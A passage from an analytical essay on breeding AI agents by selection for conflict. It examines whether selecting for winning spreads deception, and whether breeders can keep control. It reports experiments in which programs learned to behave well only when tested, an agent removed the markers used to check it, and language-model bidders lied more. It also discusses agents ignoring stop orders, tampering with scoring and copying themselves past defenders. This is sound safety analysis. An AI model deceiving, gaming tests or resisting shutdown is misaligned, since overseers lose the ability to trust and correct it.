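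Selection could also take less computation than the estimate. Evolution did not select specifically for strategic ability, and most of those worms contributed nothing to human intelligence. A breeder could select directly for planning and use much shorter lifetimes. AI systems have already reached expert level at Go, StarCraft II and Stratego with a tiny fraction of 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Language models are weaker evidence because they learn from human writing, which already contains some of what evolution and culture produced.

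Steven Byrnes argued in a 2021 essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, that researchers are unlikely to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) by repeating evolution from scratch. He distinguished a learning algorithm from what it learns during its lifetime. Evolution had to discover the brain's learning algorithm by trial and error, but researchers can write one themselves and use automated search only to fill in some of the details.

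The size of the human genome supports this comparison. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Evolution cannot have specified each connection separately, so much of the detail must come from development and learning. The capture-the-flag agents were shaped by a similar combination of selection and gradient training.

An outer search of this kind takes a great deal of compute when each trial includes a long period of learning. If every variant needed a training run as large as Grok 4's, evolving a population of twenty variants for a hundred generations would take 2,000 such runs. Researchers who understand why a design failed can usually improve it with far fewer runs.

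### Impossible to learn, or not yet found

Gradient training's failure to find a solution in one experiment does not show that it cannot learn one. Kumar and colleagues report that gradient training failed to reproduce the skull picture in the evolved network's original layout, which had relatively few connections, even though the evolved weights drew the skull in that same layout. When they rewrote the network as a series of fully connected layers that performed the same calculation, the extra connections allowed gradient training to match the picture.

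If selection finds a useful set of weights, gradient training can in principle reach the same weights from some starting point. But it may not do so from random weights, with the usual score and a practical amount of computation. That can change as training improves. A leading method failed at the video game Montezuma's Revenge in 2015, but gradient training with a better reward succeeded three years later.

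Some problems are hopeless for any method that follows its score, including selection. Suppose someone secretly chooses a group of switches from a panel of 40, and a light comes on whenever an odd number of the chosen switches are up. A player guesses the group and scores a point each time the guess predicts the light correctly. Across all possible settings of the switches, every wrong guess is right exactly half the time, even if it includes all but one of the chosen switches. Wrong guesses therefore all have the same score, or fitness, which gives no guidance towards the right group among about a trillion possibilities.

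A capability that only selection could reach would need a score that helps selection but gives gradient training nothing to use, even when that training includes exploration bonuses, archives and probabilities over choices. None of the experiments described so far has found such a capability. In several of them, though, selection found something that gradient training missed with a similar budget. For example, language models tuned with ES solved some problems that models trained by reinforcement learning did not, although the reverse also happened.

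The evidence therefore supports only the claim that gradient training did not find these capabilities at the budgets tested. For tactics and strategy, even that claim has little direct support, because few experiments have compared evolved and gradient-trained players on the same game with equal resources. A convincing test would also give the gradient-trained players exploration bonuses and an archive of past opponents, then increase their budget tenfold and a hundredfold. If they caught up, selection would only have reached the capabilities earlier or with less compute. If they stayed behind at every budget, that would be some reason to suspect that selection had reached something gradient training could not.

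## Does selecting for winning also select for deception?

Selecting for one trait often changes others. Breeders who selected chickens for fast growth also got birds with more leg problems. Selecting AI systems for winning could likewise make them more likely to deceive. Deception here means behaviour that gets others to act on false information, to the deceiver's advantage. It does not require intent, so even a simple program can deceive.

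### How a trait can spread when nobody selects for it

Animal and plant breeders use a short formula, the breeder's equation, to predict how much one generation of selection will change the average of a trait:

$$R=h^2S$$

$S$ is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the whole population's average. The heritability, $h^2$, is the share of that difference that the offspring inherit, and $R$ is the resulting change in the average. Suppose the agents in a war game have an average rating of 1,000 and the chosen parents average 1,140. If half of the parents' advantage was luck, $h^2$ is 0.5 and their offspring will average about 1,070, because even a perfect copy of the parents' weights doesn't include the luck.

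A second trait, $Y$, will also change if it tends to go with the selected trait, $X$. Breeders call this a correlated response:

$$R_Y=i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r\,\sigma_Y$$

Here $i$ is the strength of selection ($S$ in standard deviations of $X$). The terms $h_X$ and $h_Y$ are the square roots of the heritabilities of $X$ and $Y$, $r$ is the correlation between the inherited parts of the two traits, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$.

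Let $X$ be skill at winning and $Y$ a tendency to mislead opponents. If the breeder keeps the best 20 percent of agents, they will be about 1.4 standard deviations above average at winning. With $h_X$ at 0.7, their inherited skill is 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98 of its own standard deviation above average. If $r$ is 0.5, their inherited tendency to mislead is half as far above average, at 0.49. Multiplying by $h_Y$, also 0.7, gives a change in behaviour of about 0.34 standard deviations per generation. Suppose that only agents at least two standard deviations above the starting average for misleading would do real harm, which is 2.3 percent of them at first. At this rate, slightly more than half would do so after six generations.

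These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes a large population in which many small inherited differences add up. It also assumes that the variation and the correlation stay the same, but selection tends to change both, so a prediction for six generations is only a rough guide. The most important unknown is $r$. If it were −0.5, selecting for winning would reduce the tendency to mislead as fast as it increased it in the example.

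The value of $r$ depends on the contest. Misleading an opponent about the state of play is useless in draughts, where both players see the whole board, but can be very useful in a negotiation. The two traits could also be correlated because they share a cause. An agent that is good at predicting what others will do may be better at both winning and misleading others, even in a game where deception doesn't help it win.

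### Programs that exploited their neighbours and their tests

A population of honest agents can be easy to exploit. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* describes animals that always signal truthfully whether they are about to attack, and that retreat when an opponent signals an attack. A cheat that always signals an attack would win every contest, so its descendants would spread. Once cheats are common, however, the signal means little and animals that ignore it should do better, so deception can lose its initial advantage.

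One of the earliest examples of exploitation among evolving programs came from Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray filled a simulated computer's memory with programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set no fitness score. His first program was 80 instructions long, but programs of about 45 instructions soon appeared that lacked the code for copying and ran their neighbours' copying code instead. These parasites could reproduce faster because they were shorter. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by programs that took over the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

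In Tierra, nobody chose which programs to copy, so it was a small ecosystem scenario run inside a computer. Its parasites used their neighbours' code to copy themselves but sent no false signals, which makes Tierra better evidence for exploitation than for deception.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, describes a more worrying case. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

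Ofria found that the test environment always gave the programs the same inputs. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs then evolved to do the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by monitoring copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

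These programs did not represent the fact that they were being tested. The test deleted mutants that were fast everywhere and spared those that slowed down only when tested, so this behaviour became common. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent that removed the markers used to check it also benefited from a difference between what the test measured and what it was meant to measure.

### Robots that misled their rivals

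In Lausanne, Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri, Laurent Keller and colleagues bred simulated robots that could signal to one another, as described in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007). The robots shared an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. A robot gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time spent at the poison. Only eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once, so a robot that signalled the food's location could lose its own place there.

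A small network with 30 connections controlled each robot. The researchers bred 100 colonies for 500 generations under four sets of rules and repeated each experiment 20 times. The rules differed in whether the robots in a colony were identical or unrelated, and in whether selection copied the best individual robots or robots from the best colonies.

Useful signals evolved under three of the four sets of rules, and colonies found food more efficiently than when the researchers disabled the blue lights. For example, identical robots selected by colony evolved to signal near the food in 12 of the 20 repeats and near the poison in the other 8.

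Misleading signals evolved only when the robots were unrelated and selection copied the best individuals. These robots tended to light up when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 repeats other robots were still attracted to the light. The colonies did worse than colonies with no lights. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random and gathered around the food, so most of the blue light was there and robots evolved to approach it. Selection then favoured robots that lit up elsewhere.

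Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) later studied unrelated robots selected as individuals more closely, in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. The robots' blue light was most informative about the food's position in generation 16. The robots then evolved to switch it off near the food, and in the last ten generations 61.5 percent of them never lit up there, though 11.2 percent still lit up there more than half the time. As the light became less informative, robots were less attracted to it, so a robot lost less by giving away the food's position, and selection for secrecy weakened before all the robots had stopped signalling near the food.

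Deception also needs someone who relies on the signal. Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014) showed this with digital predators and prey in *From Cues to Signals*. Half of the prey were poisonous, a quarter were safe, and the remaining quarter were safe but could evolve to look like another kind. When eating a poisonous animal used up more than about 20 percent of a predator's stored food, predators nearly always evolved to avoid prey that looked poisonous. Harmless prey then evolved to look poisonous. With weaker poison, predators mostly ate whatever they met, and the prey showed no clear tendency to look poisonous.

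Selection can favour helping even when it does not act on whole groups. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* notes that robots can evolve to give up some of their own chances of survival to help others with whom they share information. A programme that breeds AI agents for conflict could reward misleading teammates, by copying the best individual from each team, or sharing information with them, by copying whole teams. Neither method gives an agent a reason to be honest with the enemy.

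### A market in which wrong answers paid

Using language models makes these experiments more relevant to present AI, but behaviour the models learned in training can be mistaken for an effect of selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question.

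Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or word fragment) it produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same language model rewrite that survivor's prompt for a new agent. This is selection in a population, with the language model as the mutation operator.

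At first, an average agent lost about the same amount per round in both markets. In the first market, an agent with the initial average accuracy of 37 percent lost about 215 units per round. In the second, an agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209. Either would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

| Market | Accuracy, first to last round (%) | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
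|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37 to 94 | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37 to 10 | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38 to 67 | 310 to 383 |

The version without selection replaced two agents at random each round. Its accuracy also rose, though not statistically significantly, which suggests that the rewriting itself may have favoured longer and more careful prompts. If so, the rewriting was partly responsible for the rise to 94 percent under selection, though accuracy was still significantly higher than without selection. The fall to 10 percent went against that tendency, so it is stronger evidence of selection.

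The model calculates more accurately when it writes out its working, so prompts that saved tokens also lowered accuracy, even though nobody selected for wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82. The surviving prompts in the token market included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator".

The agents could not have planned any of this. They had no memory and received no feedback, and Pilgrim and colleagues did not tell them, or the model that rewrote the prompts, how the market paid. The experiment shows a correlated response in language-model agents. The trait that changed was accuracy, not honesty, but a customer who could not check the answers would still have been badly misled.

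### Bidders that learned to lie better

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied lying directly. Two language-model agents competed for a contract by making promises to a client, played by GPT-4o. In one example, the client had $5,000 and needed a website in 14 days. One bidder was within budget but needed 21 days, and the other could finish in 10 but would charge at least $6,500. An honest bidder therefore had to admit a serious drawback. The client saw only what the bidders said, and another copy of GPT-4o compared their statements with the facts.

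After a session, an agent reflected on what happened and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows the results over 50 such contracts when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after (%) | Turns with a falsehood, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6, 48 | 64, 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4, 36 | 54, 70 |
| Grok 4 | 10, 40 | 36, 48 |
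| Qwen3-Max | 8, 44 | 52, 68 |
| Kimi K2 | 2, 32 | 44, 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4, 20 | 40, 60 |

All six models won more often and made false statements in more of their turns. But they had said something false in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before rewriting anything, so competition strengthened an existing tendency.

The size of the change is also hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so the two sides' win rates should average 50 percent, but before the rewrite neither side won more than 12 percent of the time with any model. The earlier figures are supposed to come from sessions in which each bidder made a single proposal, so the shares of turns and sessions containing a falsehood should be equal. For GPT-5, they are 64 and 94 percent.

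Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which means that once it is common, no rare alternative can spread. Their experiment can't show this, because it studied agents that learn from competition and had no population. Each agent rewrote its instructions once, and nobody replaced losing agents with copies of winners.

The researchers also told some agents to improve by honest means, and these agents could win too. Gemini won every contract in a smaller set of ten. However, the agents' basic instructions in this part of the study still allowed deception, and they used it. Gemini and Kimi made false statements in a smaller share of their turns than agents without the guidance, about 40 percent, but they made more separate false claims per session (more than five, compared with fewer than four).

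Agents told to use deception did better on unfamiliar contracts than agents guided towards honesty. After learning from one contract, Gemini and Qwen won all their bids on nine others when told to deceive, while Qwen won 67 percent when guided towards honesty. One reason may be that a bidder can make false promises to suit any client, but can argue honestly only from what it can really offer. The client also never found out whether the winner kept its promises. If late delivery had lost the winner its next contract, false promises might have been a poor strategy.

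### When agents remembered who was generous

In an earlier study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language-model agents play a donor game. One agent decides how much of its money to give to another, who receives twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each donor loses money on its own gift. Donors learn something about how the recipient has treated others, so giving can lead to larger gifts in return later.

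Selection acted on individual wealth. After each generation, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those built on GPT-4o, and did not increase reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. When agents could also pay to punish others, the Claude agents became even richer.

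The same rules therefore produced opposite results with different models. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the experiment had no version without selection, so some of the change may have come from how each model writes new strategies. All these models are now old, and their successors may behave differently. Still, selecting the richest Claude agents did not lead to selfishness, much as Axelrod's strategies began to cooperate once enough others cooperated in return.

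### The same effect from ordinary fine-tuning

Gradient training can also make models more deceptive when it rewards them for winning. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to sell products, win elections and attract attention on social media. Competing models wrote messages, and a simulated audience of language models chose the ones it preferred. El and Zou then fine-tuned the models on the successful messages.

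"Moloch's Bargain" reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales and a 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing in the sales task. In the election task, a 4.9 percent gain in votes came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. The largest change was in the social media task, where 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. These problems appeared even though the models were instructed to remain truthful.

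The audience selected messages and nobody bred the models, so the experiment shows that developers can get more deception just by rewarding success. The percentages can't be used to predict what would happen with real voters or customers, because the audience was simulated and the effects differed between tasks.

### Breeding models that pass the test

If a developer responds by testing each generation and copying only the models that appear honest, the test becomes part of the fitness score. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model, without using real language models. Each simulated AI holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one score for how good it looks on a safety test and another for how much good it really does. A belief that looks good but does harm counts as deceptive.

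If both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero and have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

With a fairly good test, where $\rho$ is 0.8, about 10 percent of the beliefs are deceptive and another 40 percent are harmful in ways that the test detects. If the developer removes every belief that fails, half of all beliefs go, and the share that are harmful falls from 50 percent to about 20 percent. But the remaining harmful beliefs are all deceptive ones that the test cannot detect, so repeating it would not remove any of them.

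In Eicher's simulations, models that scored well on tests produced more copies of themselves. As $\rho$ increased from 0 to 1, the good the models actually did rose from about zero to 0.4, and the share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35 percent to none. Final test scores were nearly the same at both values of $\rho$, about 0.4, so you couldn't tell from them alone which population was safe.

The simulations also included ways of improving the test. Making it gradually more accurate reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. Aiming new questions at common deceptive beliefs, with no other change, made the models' real effects slightly worse. Combining both measures with mutation worked best, reducing deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points and increasing the good that the models did. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

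Another result is less alarming than it looks. Deceptive beliefs made up 32 percent of the final population, while 10 percent of the starting beliefs came from a group designed to be deceptive. But some beliefs from the other groups were also deceptive, in that they looked good and did harm, so the true starting share was higher than 10 percent.

Real models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Eicher cites 2025 work by Joe Needham and others, who found that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. A population of such models would already have one of the abilities that Ofria's programs had to evolve, so selection would only need to favour the models that use it to behave better during tests than elsewhere.

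### What is specific to selection

Most of the danger comes from rewarding victory in contests where deception helps, whichever method the developer uses. Robots evolved by selection learned to mislead, bidders lied more after rewriting their own instructions, and El and Zou's models became more deceptive through fine-tuning. DeepNash also learned to bluff at Stratego through gradient training. No experiment described here compared selection with gradient training on the same game of deception with equal resources, so there is no evidence yet that selection produces more deception.

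Correlated traits can also appear without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. As with selection, changing one behaviour changed others because they shared something inside the model.

Selection adds one risk of its own when it copies whole winners, because it also copies traits that didn't help them win. In eight of the ten token market runs, the entire final population descended from a single founding agent. If that founder's prompt had contained an instruction to flatter the customer, the instruction could have spread to every agent unless a later rewrite removed it. ES is less prone to this because it never copies a whole winner.

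Evolving prompts or code can also remove safeguards that gradient training leaves in place. Fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore a rule in its instructions, but it cannot delete the rule or remove a monitoring program from the scaffold. A mutation operator that rewrites the instructions and scaffold can do both, and selection will keep the change if it raises the score. However, people can read an evolved prompt. Anyone who looked at the token market's prompts would have seen the demands for silence, whereas a similar change in billions of weights would be much harder to find.

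Breeders can make deception less advantageous by changing what counts as winning. They could score whole teams, let agents remember who has cheated them, or pay a bidder only after it delivers. They could also subtract points for every lie an auditor finds, but this would still favour agents whose lies the auditor misses.

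## Can the people doing the breeding stay in control?

Breeders are in control as long as they decide which variants to copy and can get rid of any they do not want. They have had this control in every project described so far, except for a few experiments with self-copying programs. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether breeders would keep it over much more capable agents. They mostly argue about AI development in general, where companies and customers do the selecting. Some of the arguments that people would stay in control do not apply when agents are bred for success in conflict.

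### Competition between breeders

Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will largely decide which AI systems spread, whatever individual developers intend. He also argues that natural selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. If both claims are true, the most widespread AI systems will tend to be selfish, even if some developers build considerate ones.

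Suppose two companies use agents for the same work. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second company's agent can do everything its rival can, plus a few profitable illegal things, so it will often do better. Competition can also weaken oversight. Supervisors who go months without having to correct an agent will start to see checking as a waste of money, and companies that stop checking will have lower costs.

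Armed forces may be under even more pressure, because falling behind could mean losing a war. If getting a person's permission to fire takes ten seconds, a side whose agents fire without asking will win many exchanges.

### Wild animals and farm animals

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection by people need not produce selfishness. An animal that puts itself first usually leaves more offspring in the wild, but a farm animal that attacks people may leave none, because the farmer decides which animals breed. Hendrycks's premise about selfishness generalises from the wild, so he needs a further argument to apply it to systems that people select.

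They also point out that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much less dangerous, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. On this view, whether competition improves safety depends on what customers and regulators reward.

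The comparison with airlines works less well for weapons. Passengers who choose a safe airline are protecting themselves, whereas most of the people a military agent might harm have no say in its purchase. Buyers will still want an agent that does not attack their own side. But armed forces often keep their failures secret, so a supplier with a poor safety record may not lose customers as Pan Am did.

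Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Their definition of domesticated would include systems that an armed force bred for lethality, if the force controlled all the copying. They compare such systems to the American Bully XL, a dog bred for aggression that can be dangerous even to its owner.

Boudry and Friederich also discuss Robotic Park, a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which the military tries to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight for control of a factory inside a huge walled area, and the winners use the factory to make more robots like themselves. Boudry and Friederich agree that many generations of such a tournament could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They cannot rule out that someone will deliberately set one up.

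Robotic Park falls between a breeder scenario and an ecosystem scenario, because people own the wall but the robots run the factory. Taking the factory away from the robots would make the process much easier to stop, but it might not change which traits spread. A breeder's program that copied whichever robots survived the fighting would favour much the same robots as before. Control over copying protects people from selfish agents only if the breeders use it to select for something other than survival.

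### Milk yield and intelligence

The traits farmers chose may also make farm animals a poor guide. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. A diagram from the paper, reproduced in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, compares animal breeding with AI breeding.

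Farmers mostly selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether people can control an animal. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people are cleverer than they are. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the paper's warning that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control". In the terms of the last section, the ability to escape is a correlated trait, and its correlation is probably positive with intelligence but close to zero with milk yield.

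An agent can be hard to control without being highly intelligent. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that the rabies virus manipulates mammals with no intelligence at all. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots no more intelligent than an animal could also do serious harm, especially if many worked together.

Müller and his co-authors also warn that imperfect limits on copying will favour whatever gets round them, just as widespread use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. Suppose 100,000 self-copying programs are loose on a network. In each round, every program tries to make two copies of itself and then shuts down. Defenders block 99 percent of the copies, but 100 of the programs have a quirk that makes them harder to detect, and the defenders block only 40 percent of theirs. On average, the numbers would change like this:

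| Round | Ordinary programs | Hard-to-detect programs | Hard-to-detect share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1,998 | 120 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 40 | 144 | 78 |
| 3 | 1 | 173 | 99.5 |

After three rounds, the defenders have removed more than 99.8 percent of the population, but nearly all the remaining programs are hard to detect, and their number is growing by 20 percent a round. This is why the researchers want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction. Partial control is also useful. If none of the programs had started with the quirk, the defenders would probably have wiped them out within a few rounds, because a small population with few mutations is less likely to contain a variant that can evade them.

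Agents in a sealed breeding programme do not copy themselves, so they cannot use self-copying to evade a limit on copying. They can still get themselves copied by obtaining an undeserved score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did when it removed the markers used to check it.

Rainey (2023), who directs the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, thinks building AI systems that can evolve by natural selection would be "a highly effective, albeit risky and unpredictable, training strategy". The risk would be lower, he writes, if people could arrange the environment so that only AI systems that benefit humanity survived. But self-replicating systems in biology evolve in directions that are hard to control or predict. His example is Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved ways to pass the tests meant to remove them.

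Rainey ends the story there, but Ofria eventually regained control because he could observe every program and delete any of them. The example supports Rainey's claim that selection is unpredictable, but it also shows that a breeder can regain control after repeated failures if the population cannot escape.

### Ability without ambition

Boudry replies that becoming more intelligent does not give an AI system any wish to escape. Chess programs have improved for decades and now play far better than any person, yet they are no harder to switch off. In his view, a drive for self-preservation or dominance has to come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection. He rejects the argument from instrumental convergence, which holds that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself because survival helps with almost any goal.

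The PNAS paper had also objected that nobody controls AI breeding centrally. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify and copy it. Some people will select for engagement, some for evading filters and some for offensive capability. Boudry answers that this is still domestication, but with many breeders, as with dogs and crops. He thinks the systems are less likely to converge on a single selfish type because their breeders want different things.

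Boudry accepts that people with bad intentions may breed harmful systems, but he attributes the harm to those people and not to blind evolution. That is a fair point about blame, but it does little to reduce concern about deliberate selection for dangerous capabilities, because that concern is about people who want to cause harm.

Boudry also expects self-replicating AI to escape eventually, through an accident or a malicious release, but does not think it would be the end of the world. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning permanently, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, which is awkward for his argument because a more intelligent species defeated less intelligent ones. He answers that escaped AI systems would face well-behaved AI systems as well as people, so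 the outcome would depend partly on which side had the better systems.

### Failures too rare to find

In July 2026, PNAS published a short commentary on the paper by Boudry, along with the authors' reply. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the paper overstated how close it was. For example, the paper described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem scenario, but people set the coding tests that determined which of its agents reproduced.

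In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even when people control it. Breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough. But behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose a bred agent attacks its own side in one battle out of 10,000. If the breeder tests it in 1,000 battles, there is a 90 percent chance that it will never attack its own side. A perfect record over 1,000 tests shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If an army then makes 1,000 copies and each fights 100 battles, the army should expect about ten attacks on its own side.

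Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders have always worked this way. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. This is true, but it sometimes went badly. *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Software also spreads much faster than dogs or potatoes. If a breeder overlooks a rare fault in a dog, that dog and perhaps some of its puppies will be dangerous, whereas a developer can install the same faulty agent on thousands of machines in a day.

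On timing, Müller and colleagues point to reports that current AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. They don't regard this copying as a result of evolution, but they think it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

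Boudry objects that people who apply this principle tend to overlook the harm of doing without a technology. He blames the principle for deaths from air pollution in countries that burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports the authors' proposed ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore disagree much more about how soon the danger might arrive than about what to ban.

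### When the task is to win a fight

The comparison with domestication is reassuring if the trait breeders select for has little to do with escaping them. But success in conflict is even more clearly related to escape than general intelligence is. To beat an opponent, an agent may need to predict what the opponent will do, conceal its own plans, find gaps in a defence and keep working when damaged. These skills could also help it get past someone trying to shut it down.

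Chess programs are a poor guide here because preventing someone from switching off the computer does not improve a program's position on the board. But if the enemy in a war simulation can jam radio signals and send false orders to cease fire, variants that keep fighting regardless will win more often. The breeder will therefore copy them, and their descendants may ignore a genuine order to stop. This argument does not depend on instrumental convergence, because the fitness score rewards survival directly.

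The effect could be weak or even reversed. An army whose agents follow orders may coordinate better and beat one whose agents don't. None of the experiments described so far measured whether the winners became harder to stop, so researchers would have to test the direction of the effect for each contest.

Selection for conflict also undermines Boudry's argument about deception. He thinks present language models only appear to deceive, because whether they are copied does not depend on fooling anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who notes that AI developers select parameters and training methods, not whole systems under pressure to survive. But a programme that copies the winners of a bluffing game selects whole systems, and whether they are copied depends on how well they mislead opponents. Breeding for victory could easily meet Boudry's two conditions for evolved deception, which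 are that it is heritable and that deceivers outcompete honest agents over many generations.

His point about the number of generations is stronger. Hillis could breed sorting networks for thousands of generations because each network was tiny, but the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks to run 80 cycles. Evolving a drive for survival from nothing in a language-model agent could therefore take far too long. But making an existing tendency more common would take much less time, and language models have already learned from human writing how people deceive others and protect themselves.

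The type of conflict also affects how dangerous an escape would be. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated species that return to the wild, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive there, although some still do. An agent bred for simulated dogfights could do almost nothing outside its simulator, and might not even be able to open a file. But an agent bred to break into computers would have practised the skills it needed to spread through a network, so relying on containment is riskiest when agents are bred for hacking.

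### Choosing what to copy and what to discard

A breeder can weaken the link between winning and escaping by changing the fitness score. In the war simulation, for example, the breeder could include genuine orders to stop and penalise agents that ignored them. Suppose that ignoring all orders to stop, genuine and false, raises an agent's win rate from 50 to 55 percent, and that one battle in 50 includes a genuine order. Over 50 battles, an agent that ignores them all gains an average of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 wins and commits one offence, so disobedience would still spread unless the penalty for each offence was greater than 2.5 wins.

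A better solution would be to remove the advantage of disobedience. If genuine orders carried a digital signature that the enemy could not forge, an agent could obey them and ignore false ones, so obedience would no longer make it lose battles. Selection would then be much less likely to favour agents that ignored their own commanders. The breeder could also discard any agent that ignored a signed order, however often it won. Neither measure would guarantee obedience outside the simulation.

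Rainey's article suggests another way to change what selection favours. He describes how two kinds of single-celled organism came to reproduce as one unit, and selection then acted on them together. A breeder could likewise score an agent and a simulated human commander as a pair, so an agent that won by cutting its commander out of decisions would not be copied. Rainey is wary of a real union between humans and AI because the humans could end up as the subordinate partner.

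Closed copying is the second safeguard. The program that makes the copies should run on a separate machine, with a fixed limit on the population, and the agents should have no access to that machine or to the internet. These restrictions are fairly easy to apply to agents that play draughts and much harder to apply to agents that need realistic computer systems to attack. Readers who commented on Boudry's essay pointed to an incident in July 2026 in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident shows that an environment can be less isolated than its owners believe, but it is not evidence that selection makes agents harder to contain.

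Rana and Singh want rules that an auditor could check. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep lineage records listing changes to each version's prompts, memory, tools, added weights and reward model. They could not release agents that could deploy themselves without supervision or obtain cloud computers on their own. Every variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests chosen in advance, including some in unfamiliar conditions.

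Rana and Singh describe their conditions for release as thresholds, but they do not say how many shutdown tests an agent must pass or what failure rate would be acceptable. Both numbers should depend on how many copies the developer plans to run, as the battle example shows. Their rules would also apply mainly to developers who cooperate, since someone secretly breeding a weapon would be unlikely to keep records for an auditor.

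A breeder who wants to stay in control can use lineage records to discard a whole family of agents. Suppose an agent in generation 40 tampers with the scoring program, and the records trace the responsible change to an agent in generation 31. Deleting only the agents caught tampering would leave relatives that carry the same change but have not yet tampered or have done so unnoticed. The breeder can instead delete every descendant of the generation 31 agent. This is harder if the breeder has been merging agents, because the change may have spread to other families. *The Selfish Machine* notes that technologies often borrow from one another in this way, which tangles their lines of descent.

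If the change has spread to the whole population, the only safe course is to go back to the stored agents of generation 30 and lose ten generations of progress. A researcher can usually accept that loss. But an armed force that believed its rival was only a few generations behind would be under the pressure Hendrycks describes, and might keep its best fighters and hope the tampering was harmless.

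## Would someone seeking dangerous capabilities need selection?

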